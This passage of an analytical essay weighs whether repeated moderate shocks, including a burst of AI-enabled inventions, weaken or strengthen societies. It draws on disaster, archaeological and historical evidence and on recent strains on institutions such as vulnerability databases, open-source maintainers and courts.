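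The choice of measure also changes the apparent speed of repair. The European Commission's INFORM risk index counts people affected by recent shocks, with half weight for those affected in the second year back and a quarter for those in the third. This is equivalent to repairing half of the remaining damage each year, the rate in the simplest version of the damage model. National income, by contrast, shows no recovery toward its old trend within twenty years of a cyclone. People may have housing and work again long before the economy makes up the growth it lost.

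Natural hazards often strike the same place in quick succession. de Ruiter and colleagues combined records of earthquakes and tropical cyclones from 1960 to 2016 and looked for events within 30 days of each other in the same district. About 800 million people live in places where the relative frequency of such pairs was at least 20 per cent. But the count includes any tropical storm whose track passed within 80 kilometers, so many of these pairs did little damage. Parts of the Philippines and Taiwan have experienced such pairs for decades without entering a downward spiral, which suggests that repeated hazards within a month don't usually start one.

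According to the same review, vulnerability usually rises soon after a disaster because of direct damage, but may fall later as people prepare better or build defenses. For example, a second storm a month after the first would hit roofs that are still broken, but within ten years people may have built stronger ones. This change over time would reconcile the two kinds of evidence.

### Slower recovery before a breakdown

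A society may recover from shocks more slowly before it breaks down. Disturbances fade more slowly in a system near a tipping point, as they do in the damage model when the yearly inflow is high. Scientists call this critical slowing down. One sign is rising autocorrelation, meaning that each year's figure increasingly resembles the previous year's, because the effects of a bad year have not worn off. Fluctuations also tend to become larger.

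Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues looked for these signs in the southwestern United States between about 500 and 1300 (*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, 2021). Tree rings from the many building timbers recovered there show roughly how much construction took place each year. Construction fell sharply five times, usually as people abandoned old settlements and took up new styles of pottery and architecture.

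Autocorrelation in tree-felling rose for decades before all but one of these breaks. The team generated 1,000 random series with similar fluctuations and estimated that such a consistent rise would occur by chance about once in 260 attempts. Skeletons and other remains also suggest that violence increased toward the end of three of the periods.

Weather alone does not explain when the periods ended. The tree rings also show how much of the area was suitable for growing maize, the main food, and many bad spells passed without ending a period. Two of the periods did end in poor years, but the same societies had survived worse ones. As premise 5 predicts, these societies broke down during shocks that they had once withstood.

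However, the study does not show that earlier shocks had weakened these societies. Scheffer and colleagues suspect internal pressures, such as growing population and conflict. Their measure is also indirect, because it assumes that insecurity and discontent affected how regularly people cut timber. Unlike the other breaks, the last one had no clear warning signs, which is hard to square with any theory of slow weakening. It came during a severe climatic downturn that began in the 1270s, and it ended with all the remaining farmers leaving the Four Corners region. The data for that period are short and noisy, but a harsh enough drought may have been able to break up a society that had not already been weakened.

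A loss of resilience does not always lead to disaster. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* compares Mesa Verde with the Zuni area farther south. In both places, settlement sizes became markedly more uneven before a major change. Mesa Verde then fragmented and became violent, while the Zuni built more inclusive ritual spaces and remained stable. The warning signal was stronger at Mesa Verde, but two cases are too few to establish how strong a signal indicates danger.

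Whole states seem to become more fragile too, at least when they are young. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death at each age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off. If surviving shocks generally made states stronger, the risk should have fallen. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on both studies, describes droughts and other outside shocks as "just triggers that are effective, or not", depending on a society's internal dynamics.

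Accumulated shocks are only one possible reason for the pattern. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental degradation, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model with another internal cause. The population grows until there are too few elite positions to go round, which limits many states to about 200 years. Only 30 per cent of states in the model end in this kind of crisis. Neighbors annex the rest, so a state can end without its society breaking down.

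It is also unclear whether modern states age in this way. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that the team studied 324 states but stopped at 1800, partly because many later states still exist and partly because state dynamics have since changed fundamentally. *Cliophysics* reports that in some African countries, the risk of failure for modern regimes was high at first, then steady, and rose again late as problems accumulated. In others, it followed different patterns.

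### Thirty thousand years of downturns

The main evidence that repeated shocks strengthen societies comes from prehistory. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population downturns over 30,000 years in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics. Without census records, the study used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough index of human activity, since more charcoal, bones and seeds suggest more people. A downturn is a period when the index falls significantly below its expected growth.

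They scored each downturn in two ways. If b is the index at the start, x its lowest point and e its level at the end, then for a population that ends below where it began:

resistance = 1 − 2(b − x)/(b + (b − x))

resilience = 2(b − x)/((b − x) + (b − e)) − 1

A resistance of 1 means the index did not fall, and a resilience of 1 means it recovered completely. For example, if the index falls from 100 to 80 and ends at 96, both scores are about 0.67. The median resilience was 0.64, equivalent to recovering about 78 per cent of the fall.

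Of the factors Riris and colleagues tested, the frequency of downturns had the strongest relationship with both scores, accounting for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people who lived in other ways, but were also more resilient overall. The researchers speculate that hard times led people to learn about their land and strengthen the networks through which they shared knowledge.

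The study's definition of frequency weakens this result. It divides the number of downturns a region has had so far, including the current one, by the length of the current one. A region's third downturn therefore scores 60 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 300, although the region has had the same number of earlier downturns in both cases. A short downturn also gives a population less time to shrink, so it will often be shallow whether or not people learned from earlier ones. Part of the relationship could therefore come from the definition. A better test would compare downturns of similar length that followed many earlier ones with those that followed few.

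The sample is selective too. The team left out regions with no reported downturns, so they could not compare people who had frequent downturns with people who had hardly any. A population that died out in its first downturn also could not contribute later ones. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) found that people kept using a remote upland site in the north of Ireland throughout the climate swings of the last thousand years. Studies of declines rarely include places like this, where little went wrong.

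Causes are also hard to establish. The cause is unclear in 65 of the 154 downturns. *Sparse radiocarbon data confound culture-climate links in late pre-columbian amazonia*, an earlier paper by Riris, is about how easily archaeologists can misjudge the effects of climate when data are sparse.

Even if the relationship is real, it is hard to apply to a burst of inventions because the process was so slow. The survivors' descendants may have become hardier over a thousand years, but a government could face twenty new technologies in a decade. The median downturn lasted 98 years, so most people who saw one begin never saw it end. In 86 per cent of cases the index was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, and another downturn often interrupted the recovery.

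Ecologists have found a similar contradiction. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* reports that forests regrow faster in regions with a long history of frequent disturbance, while studies of recent, rapid damage by people find that more disturbance slows recovery. A likely reason is that trees take many generations to adapt, and logging happens too quickly for that.

### Fewer failures but larger ones

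If people learn from failures, preventing small ones could leave them unprepared for a large one. Manheim argues that moderate spending on safety can do this because it makes failures rarer without eliminating them, so dependence keeps growing unnoticed and the next failure brings down a larger and more closely connected system.

Suppose a company adds one computer system a year that depends on all the others, and after each breakdown it simplifies and starts again. If breakdowns come every 5 years, each one disables 5 systems. If better maintenance makes them come every 20 years, each one disables 20. Both average one disabled system a year, but a repair team that can handle ten at once copes easily with 5 and not with 20.

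Manheim argues for this without data, but flood control is a real example. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it, and the rare flood that overtops it destroys far more than it would have on empty fields. Riris and colleagues mention a similar case in which the Norse settlers of Greenland turned to seafood, which protected them from crop failure in the short term but made them more vulnerable to long-term cooling.

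Manheim's argument applies mainly where safety spending hides problems without teaching anyone about them. It does not hold for airlines, which have made fatal crashes far rarer since the 1970s without making them larger. The deadliest accident, a collision between two airliners on a Tenerife runway, was in 1977. Crash investigators publish their findings and pilots report near misses, so people can learn even from failures that almost happened. Engineers can also limit how far a failure spreads, and one plane's crash does not bring down others.

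Some defenses fit only known dangers. Manheim notes that engineers build fault-tolerant systems to tolerate the faults they expect, and often trim the number of backups to save money. Such a system may run perfectly for years and then have no backup for an unfamiliar fault.

### When shocks teach and when they weaken

Whether repeated shocks leave a society weaker or stronger probably depends most on the time between them. People need to repair the damage, work out what happened, and then build something better. If the next shock comes before they finish the repairs, they face it weaker than before, but if they have completed all three steps, they may face it stronger.

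Lessons from one disaster also have to fit the next, and they can make a different kind of disaster worse. Cyclones are much alike, and countries that have more of them lose less to them. But moving a village off the slopes of a volcano may put it on a floodplain. Many houses in Haiti had heavy concrete roofs, which hold up well in a hurricane but crush people in an earthquake.

Outside help saves lives, but it did not restore national income after the average cyclone. Such help also depends on others having resources to spare. The last Pueblo farmers of the Four Corners could move south and southeast because other communities there still had land. Aid agencies that have sent tents and doctors to one city have fewer to send to the next.

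In the cyclone data, rich countries lost income for as long as poor ones did, but the same 7 per cent loss may do more harm in a poor country, where people may have to cut back on meals rather than holidays. Wealth may also help a country withstand several disasters in a row. In the summer of 2018, Japan had an earthquake near Osaka, deadly floods and landslides, a heatwave and its strongest typhoon in 25 years. A day and a half after the typhoon, another earthquake left around 3 million people without power. Hundreds of people died over the summer, but Japan's government and economy kept working. A poorer country might have needed years of foreign aid after any one of the larger disasters.

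A burst of different inventions looks unfavorable on most of these counts. The shocks would come close together, the harms would be unfamiliar, and outside help would be scarce because software that causes trouble in one country can reach the others within days. Wealth is the exception, since the burst would probably make many countries richer.

A simple calculation shows how much the similarity of harms might matter. Suppose a country suffers ten incidents, each of which would do 2 points of damage to an unprepared society. If they are all of one kind, and each teaches people enough to cut the damage from the next by a fifth, the total is 8.9 points. If all ten are different and no lesson carries over, the total is 20. If they are different but half of each lesson carries over, so that each incident cuts the next one's damage by a tenth, the total is 13. The two lower totals assume that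 people apply each lesson before the next incident. If applying a lesson takes two years and all ten incidents come within two years, even identical incidents do 20 points of damage.

It therefore matters how much of what people learn from one shock applies to others. Training bank staff to spot cloned voices does little to help anyone detect a new poison in groundwater. But backup generators, spare hospital beds, emergency savings and officials who have practiced working together are useful in almost any crisis. A country that responded to its first few incidents by building up these reserves would be better prepared for whatever came next than one that bought a separate defense against each incident and might be ready only for harms it had already seen.

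If most of the new harms came from software, specific lessons would carry over better too, because the attacks would be so alike.

### Britain during industrialization

Nineteenth-century Britain is probably the closest historical comparison to a burst of inventions. Steam engines, railways, chemical works and crowded industrial towns caused many moderate harms within a few generations. People repaired most of the damage, but slowly. The dates below are rough because none of these problems began or ended in a single year.

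| Harm | Early warning | Main remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child labor in textile mills | A weak law in 1802 | A law with inspectors to enforce it, 1833 | 31 years |
| Cholera in London's water | The epidemic of 1832 | New sewers; the last major epidemic was in 1866 | 34 years |
| Railway collisions | A fatal accident at the opening of the Liverpool–Manchester line, 1830 | Compulsory safer signaling and brakes, 1889 | 59 years |
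| Jaw disease from white phosphorus matches | Doctors' reports in the 1840s | A ban in force from 1910 | More than 60 years |
| Coal smoke | A parliamentary inquiry in 1819 | The Clean Air Act, 1956 | 137 years |

Ignorance explains only some of the delay. Most doctors at first blamed cholera on foul air, which made it hard to choose the right remedy. But factories were making matches from a safer form of phosphorus in the 1850s, half a century before white phosphorus was banned. White phosphorus stayed in use because it was cheaper and the people it made sick had little power. AI could have shortened the search for the cause of cholera, but it is less clear that it would have persuaded match manufacturers to accept higher costs.

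These delays did great harm. Life expectancy in England stayed at around 40 from the 1820s to about 1870, while output per person grew by more than half. Yet the state's capacity grew. London got a professional police force in 1829, inspectors began visiting factories in the 1830s, and from 1842 the government collected an income tax in peacetime. New harms were one reason for the new inspectors and public health boards. In the damage model's terms, more damage led to more repair capacity, the opposite of what premise 4 requires.

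That growth took decades, and speeding it up tenfold would have been difficult. For example, Parliament agreed to pay for London's sewers in 1858, 26 years after the first epidemic there, and engineers opened the main system in 1865. Even if better science and quicker politics had eliminated those 26 years, the seven years of construction would have taken up most of a compressed decade.

Britain is also a favorable example, because it was already rich and owned much of the new technology. In the war of 1839–42, it used some of the same inventions against China's Qing dynasty, attacking the coast and rivers with steamships. Britain and France fought a second war against the dynasty in 1856–60, during the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, which killed perhaps 20 million people. Population growth and corruption had weakened the dynasty before these wars, so foreign technology was only one of its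 troubles. To defeat the rebels, the court had to let provincial leaders raise their own armies and taxes, and it never fully regained control of either.

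## How incidents use up the capacity of governments and other institutions

According to Premise 4, unrepaired damage lowers state capacity and resilience, but the British state grew stronger under strain while the Qing state grew weaker. The way a single incident uses up institutions' capacity helps to explain the difference. The institutions that deal with the incident recover some of that capacity within weeks and some only after years.

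### The parts of state capacity

Hanson and Sigman's three dimensions of state capacity cover raising money, enforcing the law and administering services. A fourth part of state capacity is legitimacy, people's belief that a government is entitled to be obeyed. Legitimacy greatly reduces the need for enforcement. Most people pay their taxes and stop at red lights with no official watching, and a government that had to compel each of them would need far more police than any country has.

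Suppose criminals use AI-made identity documents to claim housing benefit in the names of 5,000 real people. The benefits office pays some of the claims, then suspends new payments while clerks check every claimant. Detectives trace the money, and prosecutors bring a few dozen cases to courts that are already busy. Families with genuine claims wait two months and fall behind on their rent.

| Part of state capacity | What the fraud uses | Usually recovers within months | May take years |
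|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Stolen payments, overtime, new software | Costs that a reserve can cover | Debt, and the interest on it |
| Legal enforcement | Detectives, prosecutors, court time | Hours spent on the case | Unsolved cases that encourage other criminals |
| Administration | Clerks who check claims | Postponed routine work | Experienced clerks who quit |
| Legitimacy | The patience of genuine claimants | Anger at a short delay | A belief that the office is incompetent or unfair |

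Most incidents use staff time, which is the easiest resource to recover because clerks return to their normal work when the case closes. Debt lasts longer. California borrowed about $20 billion from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic and still owed roughly that much in 2025, when interest cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The debt left California with less money for the next emergency, but the state could still govern and went on running schools and collecting taxes.

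The response to an incident can do more damage than the incident itself. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that Bulgarian gangs had cheated the country's benefits system out of a few million euros. Politicians demanded a crackdown, and the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud, often over small mistakes in their paperwork. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensation is costing billions of euros. The gangs were only part of the cause, since the authority had treated some parents harshly even before 2013. But the case shows how a moderate fraud can lead a government to damage its own legitimacy.

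### Why a little extra work can cause long delays

An office that is nearly at full capacity can absorb very little extra work. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and take a random time to handle. If an office can handle c cases a week and a cases arrive, the average time from arrival to completion, in weeks, is

1/(c − a)

If an office can handle 100 cases a week and 80 arrive, a case takes a little over eight hours on average. If 95 arrive, it takes about a day and a half, and if 99 arrive, it takes a week. If 100 arrive, the average never settles, because the queue tends to keep growing.

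This makes overlapping harms easy to miss. If one new technology sends the office four extra cases a week, the average time rises from about eight hours to ten and a half, which hardly anyone would notice. Five such technologies would bring the total to 100 cases a week, yet reviewers who assessed each one separately would find it harmless.

The formula omits that real offices can hire people, work faster, or turn cases away. But hiring takes time and money, and turning cases away reduces the service the office exists to provide.

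### Hospitals and volunteers

Many institutions that repair damage are outside government. In May 2021, a ransomware attack disrupted the hospitals of Scripps Health in San Diego for about four weeks. Two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked received about a third more patients by ambulance than in the previous four weeks, and the number of their patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled.

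Scripps is a large organization, and it survived. St. Margaret's Health in Spring Valley, Illinois, could not submit insurance claims for months after a ransomware attack in 2021, and it closed in 2023. Its managers also blamed the pandemic and a shortage of staff, so nobody can say how much of the closure was due to the attack. Cumulative damage would probably look like this in practice, with institutions failing under several burdens at once.

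Software depends on an even less protected group. Banks, hospitals and governments use open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and these are often maintained by only a few volunteers. The volunteers do public work without the power to tax, hire or compel, and they can quit at any time.

Overwork among maintainers can create an opening for attackers. The volunteer who ran XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, had told users that he was struggling to keep up. Several accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control, and he gradually gave it to a helpful contributor called Jia Tan, who hid a back door in the program in early 2024. An engineer at Microsoft found it within weeks because his logins were taking half a second longer than they should. This is a clear example of compounding, in which maintainers fall behind on their work and the next attack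 becomes easier, though one case can't establish how common it is.

AI-written security reports have added to the burden. Curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, has a security team of about seven people. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that each security report took three or four members half an hour to three hours each. Only about one report in twenty that year described a real flaw, and many of the others were AI-written nonsense. At that rate, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours on reports for every real flaw. In January 2026 Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports, to discourage bad ones.

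### Software flaws found, fixed and exploited

The reports have since become much better and far more numerous. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the organizations that assign numbers to security flaws had recorded over 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Counts vary slightly by tracker, and KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives 100,222 from VulnCheck and 97,664 from CVE.ICU, against 48,150 for all of 2025.

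A recorded flaw is usually a mistake that a programmer made months or years earlier, not a new incident. The software was just as weak before anyone found the flaw, and recording it is the first step in fixing it. The figure of 100,000 therefore shows how much work there is for the people who write and install fixes. It would be a mistake to enter it in the damage model as 100,000 new points of damage.

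The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a closer measure of actual harm than the number recorded. By VulnCheck's count, the share exploited has stayed near 1.4 per cent. Because the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, a steady share means that the number exploited has doubled too. If 1.4 per cent holds for both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026.

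Google's figures are much lower but also rising. Its threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is an annual rate about two thirds higher (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Neither count measures losses, since attackers may use one flaw against a single firm and another against a thousand hospitals. The evidence therefore suggests that harm has grown more slowly than the workload, or at most as fast.

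Repair has sped up greatly where a rich company owns the code. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update fixed more flaws than it had fixed in any full year before 2026. September's update, with nearly 1,000 fixes, was about ten times the usual size. Microsoft credits large language models for the number of flaws found, and Krebs presumes that AI also helped write many of the fixes. Attackers were exploiting only one of October's flaws when the update came out.

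The work then passes to Microsoft's customers. Corporate security teams often test each update before installing it, in case it breaks other software, and 1,400 fixes strain teams used to about a hundred. They can start with the flaws that attackers are known to use. Only 26 of the additions to the US government's catalog of exploited flaws up to mid-October were Microsoft's. But teams can't ignore the other flaws until they appear there, because Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to identify flaws from published fixes and attack anyone who hasn't installed them.

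Open-source software has no equivalent of Microsoft's engineers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given security researchers access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Two news reports, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), give the project's figures for November 2:

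| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers and not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

By these figures, maintainers had fixed about one in 23 of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure" and notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

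The true number of repairs is certainly higher than 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates, some of which other people had presumably found and fixed first. Later in November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed fixes in open-source projects, out of 5,087 flaws. That is still only about one in eight, so flaws are being found faster than they are fixed.

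Checking reports is also a bottleneck. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Its new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers receive reports that no person has checked. Curl's experience suggests that maintainers may have to check many reports that reveal no serious flaw. Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November and had finished judging 25, of which 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. OSS Scanner is voluntary, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says it is for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. When a project joins, however, the checking passes from Anthropic's employees to maintainers, who are often unpaid.

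Maintainers will soon have less time as well. Anthropic has generally given them 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic is making the change because a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it won't stay secret for three months. It accepts that this may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to send a suggested fix with each report where possible, to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and to negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. However, the deadlines depend on how fast attackers are getting, and volunteers with full-time jobs have no more spare time to meet them than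 before.

### A backlog that outlived its cause

When a flaw enters the public record, security teams need to know how serious it is and which products it affects. Many get this information from the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. About 300,000 people used it in one month in 2026. Until 2024, its analysts generally kept up with new flaws.

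The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes the backlog that followed to a lapsed contract and lost funding. AI did not cause it. The firm that supplied the analysts became ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses after a larger company bought it. NIST knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement ready when the contract lapsed in February 2024. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had also stopped contributing $3.8 million a year, about half of the database's funding. Work almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

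A three-month gap thus became nine months of reduced capacity. By June 2024, some 13,000 flaws were waiting to be processed. NIST said it would clear them by the end of September, which would have meant processing about 6,200 a month. The inspectors calculated that even a full, trained team could have processed only about 5,300 a month, and NIST never exceeded 5,000. By the end of 2025, the backlog was over 27,000.

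The inspectors' figures imply that about 3,000 new flaws were arriving each month in mid-2024. At that rate, a full team could have cleared the backlog of 13,000 in under six months. In 2025, when about 4,000 arrived each month, clearing the same number would have taken ten months. In August 2026 Google counted 10,740 new flaws, twice what even a full team could process, so the backlog could only grow.

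NIST's capacity had increased. NIST (2026) says it processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there". NIST then stopped trying to analyze every flaw. It now gives priority to the most dangerous ones, such as those that attackers are known to exploit, and has moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". This is sensible triage, but users have to analyze the remaining flaws themselves or pay someone else to do it.

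NIST was sometimes slow to do even its most urgent work. It says it always gave priority to flaws that attackers were exploiting, but the Office of Inspector General found that it took more than one working day to process 34 per cent of them. Both can be true, because NIST had set no deadline and the inspectors chose the one-day standard themselves. The delay matters because federal agencies have only two weeks to fix such flaws. The inspectors warn that the backlog makes critical flaws more likely to go unfixed, but they don't say how many attacks resulted.

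The database has also lost some trust. Of the security professionals the inspectors surveyed, 75 per cent said they had relied less on it since the backlog began. All the respondents had signed an open letter of complaint, so they are not typical. Even so, 80 per cent agreed that the database offered information they could not get elsewhere.

The backlog is good evidence that a short interruption can leave lasting damage when the workload keeps rising, but much weaker evidence that new technologies exhaust governments. The missing money was trivial for the United States, and the official in charge was unwilling to ask for more. NIST and CISA duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. Analysts spent time scoring the severity of flaws that others had already scored, even though the inspectors' own specialists gave the same flaw identical ratings only 12 per cent of the time. Better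 management might have prevented most of the backlog. But a burst of invention would hit real institutions, some of which have lapsed contracts and half-trained staff.

### Courts, colleges and research grants

AI has also made it easier to produce documents that officials have to read. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases worldwide in which somebody relied on material that AI had invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It had more than 500 entries by late 2025, and during that year the rate of new cases rose from about two a week to two or three a day. Judges have responded with fines and orders that lawyers disclose their use of AI. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated.

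Someone has to look up every false citation. In 2025, two US federal judges also withdrew rulings of their own after their staff used AI to help draft them and introduced errors. But the detected cases are a tiny fraction of the total, since US federal trial courts alone receive some 300,000 civil cases a year. The detected cases show that courts have a new kind of work, but they do not yet show that it has slowed the courts down.

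California's community colleges, which admit nearly everyone who applies, received about 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024. These led to some 223,000 suspected fake enrollments by criminals seeking financial aid, some of whom used chatbots to hand in coursework. The colleges had at least $11 million in unrecoverable losses, a small sum for a system of 116 colleges. But genuine students also found courses full, and teachers had to work out which of their students were real. In mid-2025 the US Department of Education began requiring some first-time applicants for aid to prove their identity, which catches criminals but also delays honest people who lack the right documents.

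The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found a less burdensome remedy. In July 2025 it announced a limit of six grant applications a year for each lead researcher, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It said that AI might have written some of the applications. Very few researchers had ever submitted more than six in a year, so the limit affects almost nobody. It works because the agency knows who the applicants are, whereas a benefits office could not stop a criminal with 5,000 stolen identities by allowing one claim per person.

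### Crises that build capacity

Crises can also leave governments stronger. The number of Americans who paid federal income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945. In 1943, Congress made employers deduct the tax from wages to collect money for the Second World War more quickly, and employers still do this. The war was unusual, however, because nearly everybody could see the danger and agreed that the government should have more money to meet it.

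South Korea offers an example closer to a gray ball. An outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015 infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government's slow response was widely unpopular, and afterward legislators allowed regulators to approve tests quickly in an emergency and gave health officials stronger powers to trace contacts. When COVID-19 reached the country in January 2020, regulators approved the first commercial test about two weeks later. A moderate shock improved the response to a much worse one, which is the reverse of premise 4. But South Korea had nearly five years between the outbreaks, a rich economy, and a second disease similar enough to the first for the lessons to apply.

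AI can raise administrative output as well. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from check fraud in the year to September 2024. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 officials with an AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but a separate evaluation by Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that using an assistant had made its staff more productive. Both British studies tested tools far weaker than those of late 2026, and Microsoft's record updates suggest that newer tools can do much more for an organization able to use them.

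Efforts to build government capacity to handle the flood of software flaws are so far mostly plans. The US government has started a program called Gold Eagle to coordinate the fixing of flaws that AI finds. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) consider its promises overblown but think it could help organizations decide what to fix first. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA legally responsible for the program that maintains the list of flaws, after a contracting failure threatened that program too.

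The National Vulnerability Database may also get better tools. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August 2026 how to modernize the database for AI-driven research. By then the backlog was two and a half years old, and new flaws were arriving more than three times as fast as in mid-2024.

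## When a later shock becomes unrecoverable

A government can continue to exist while its backlog grows. According to premise 5, however, damage can weaken a country so much that it never recovers from a shock it would once have survived. Supporting the claim that a country would never recover requires a different kind of evidence from that on cyclones, hospitals or software flaws.

### Three degrees of loss

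Societies often suffer serious damage and recover. Civilizational devastation, in Bostrom's sense, is much worse but may still be temporary. Whether the loss is permanent depends on what happens afterward.

The Black Death of 1347–51 killed between a third and half of Europe's people, and it may have passed Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. Kingdoms, universities and trade routes survived, but England's population took about three centuries to return to its earlier level. An observer in 1450 would have seen a hundred years without recovery and could easily have concluded that the loss was permanent.

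*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating a failure to recover by a certain date as proof of permanence, because a collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why rebuilding would stay impossible. People can also recover without restoring the old institutions, as long as they regain enough capacity for a viable future.

The paper distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. Evidence for one outcome is not evidence for the others. For example, an event that destroyed every government would not cause extinction unless something also killed the survivors, who would be scattered across the world and depend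 on infrastructure to different degrees.

The paper's accounting makes the gap between catastrophe and permanent loss explicit:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century and Q is 95 per cent. The risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is then 0.5 per cent. If accumulated damage doubles the chance of a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 per cent. If the damage also lowers Q to 90 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent. The first four premises could at most justify the doubling. Premise 5 also needs evidence about Q, which is much harder to get.

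Q can be misleading by itself. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 5 of those 100 end in permanent loss. If a safety program prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones, Q falls from 95 to about 90 per cent, even though the number of futures ending in permanent loss also falls, from 5 to 4. Q falls because the program mostly prevented recoverable catastrophes.

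### One solar storm in two countries

Suppose a solar storm destroys eight large transformers in a healthy country. The country has twelve spares, trained crews to install them, and hospitals with two weeks of generator fuel. Engineers ration power, install the spares within a month, and order replacements.

The same storm then hits a second country. Five years earlier, the two countries were alike. Since then, attack drones, malicious software and a faulty new insulating oil have each destroyed four of the second country's transformers. Engineers replaced all twelve with spares from the warehouse, and the government put off buying more. New transformers now take two years to arrive. Water pumps stop, firms close and skilled workers emigrate. Tax revenue falls until the government cannot pay for the transformers it has ordered, which may put the country past its tipping point.

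In the second country, the storm is the trigger and the empty warehouse is part of the underlying cause. Research on past collapses broadly supports this distinction, according to Arnscheidt and colleagues. A particular hazard may set off a collapse, but feedback inside the society determines its course. The second country's loss still need not be permanent, since a neighbor could lend it eight transformers.

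It is hard to say how far each of the three earlier technologies was responsible for the collapse. The usual test is whether the collapse would have happened without it. Without the drones, the malware or the oil, the country would have had four spares left. If it needed only four to get through the storm, it would have survived, so by this test each technology was fully responsible. If it needed all eight, it would still have collapsed, so by the same test none of them was responsible, even though together they emptied the warehouse.

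The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids these all-or-nothing answers. It adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and counts how often each one tips the country into collapse. If the country needed four spares, the method attributes a quarter of the collapse to the storm and a quarter to each of the three technologies. If the country needed eight, the storm's share is half and each technology's is a sixth. The drones did the same damage in both cases, so a technology's share depends partly on how much reserve the country needed.

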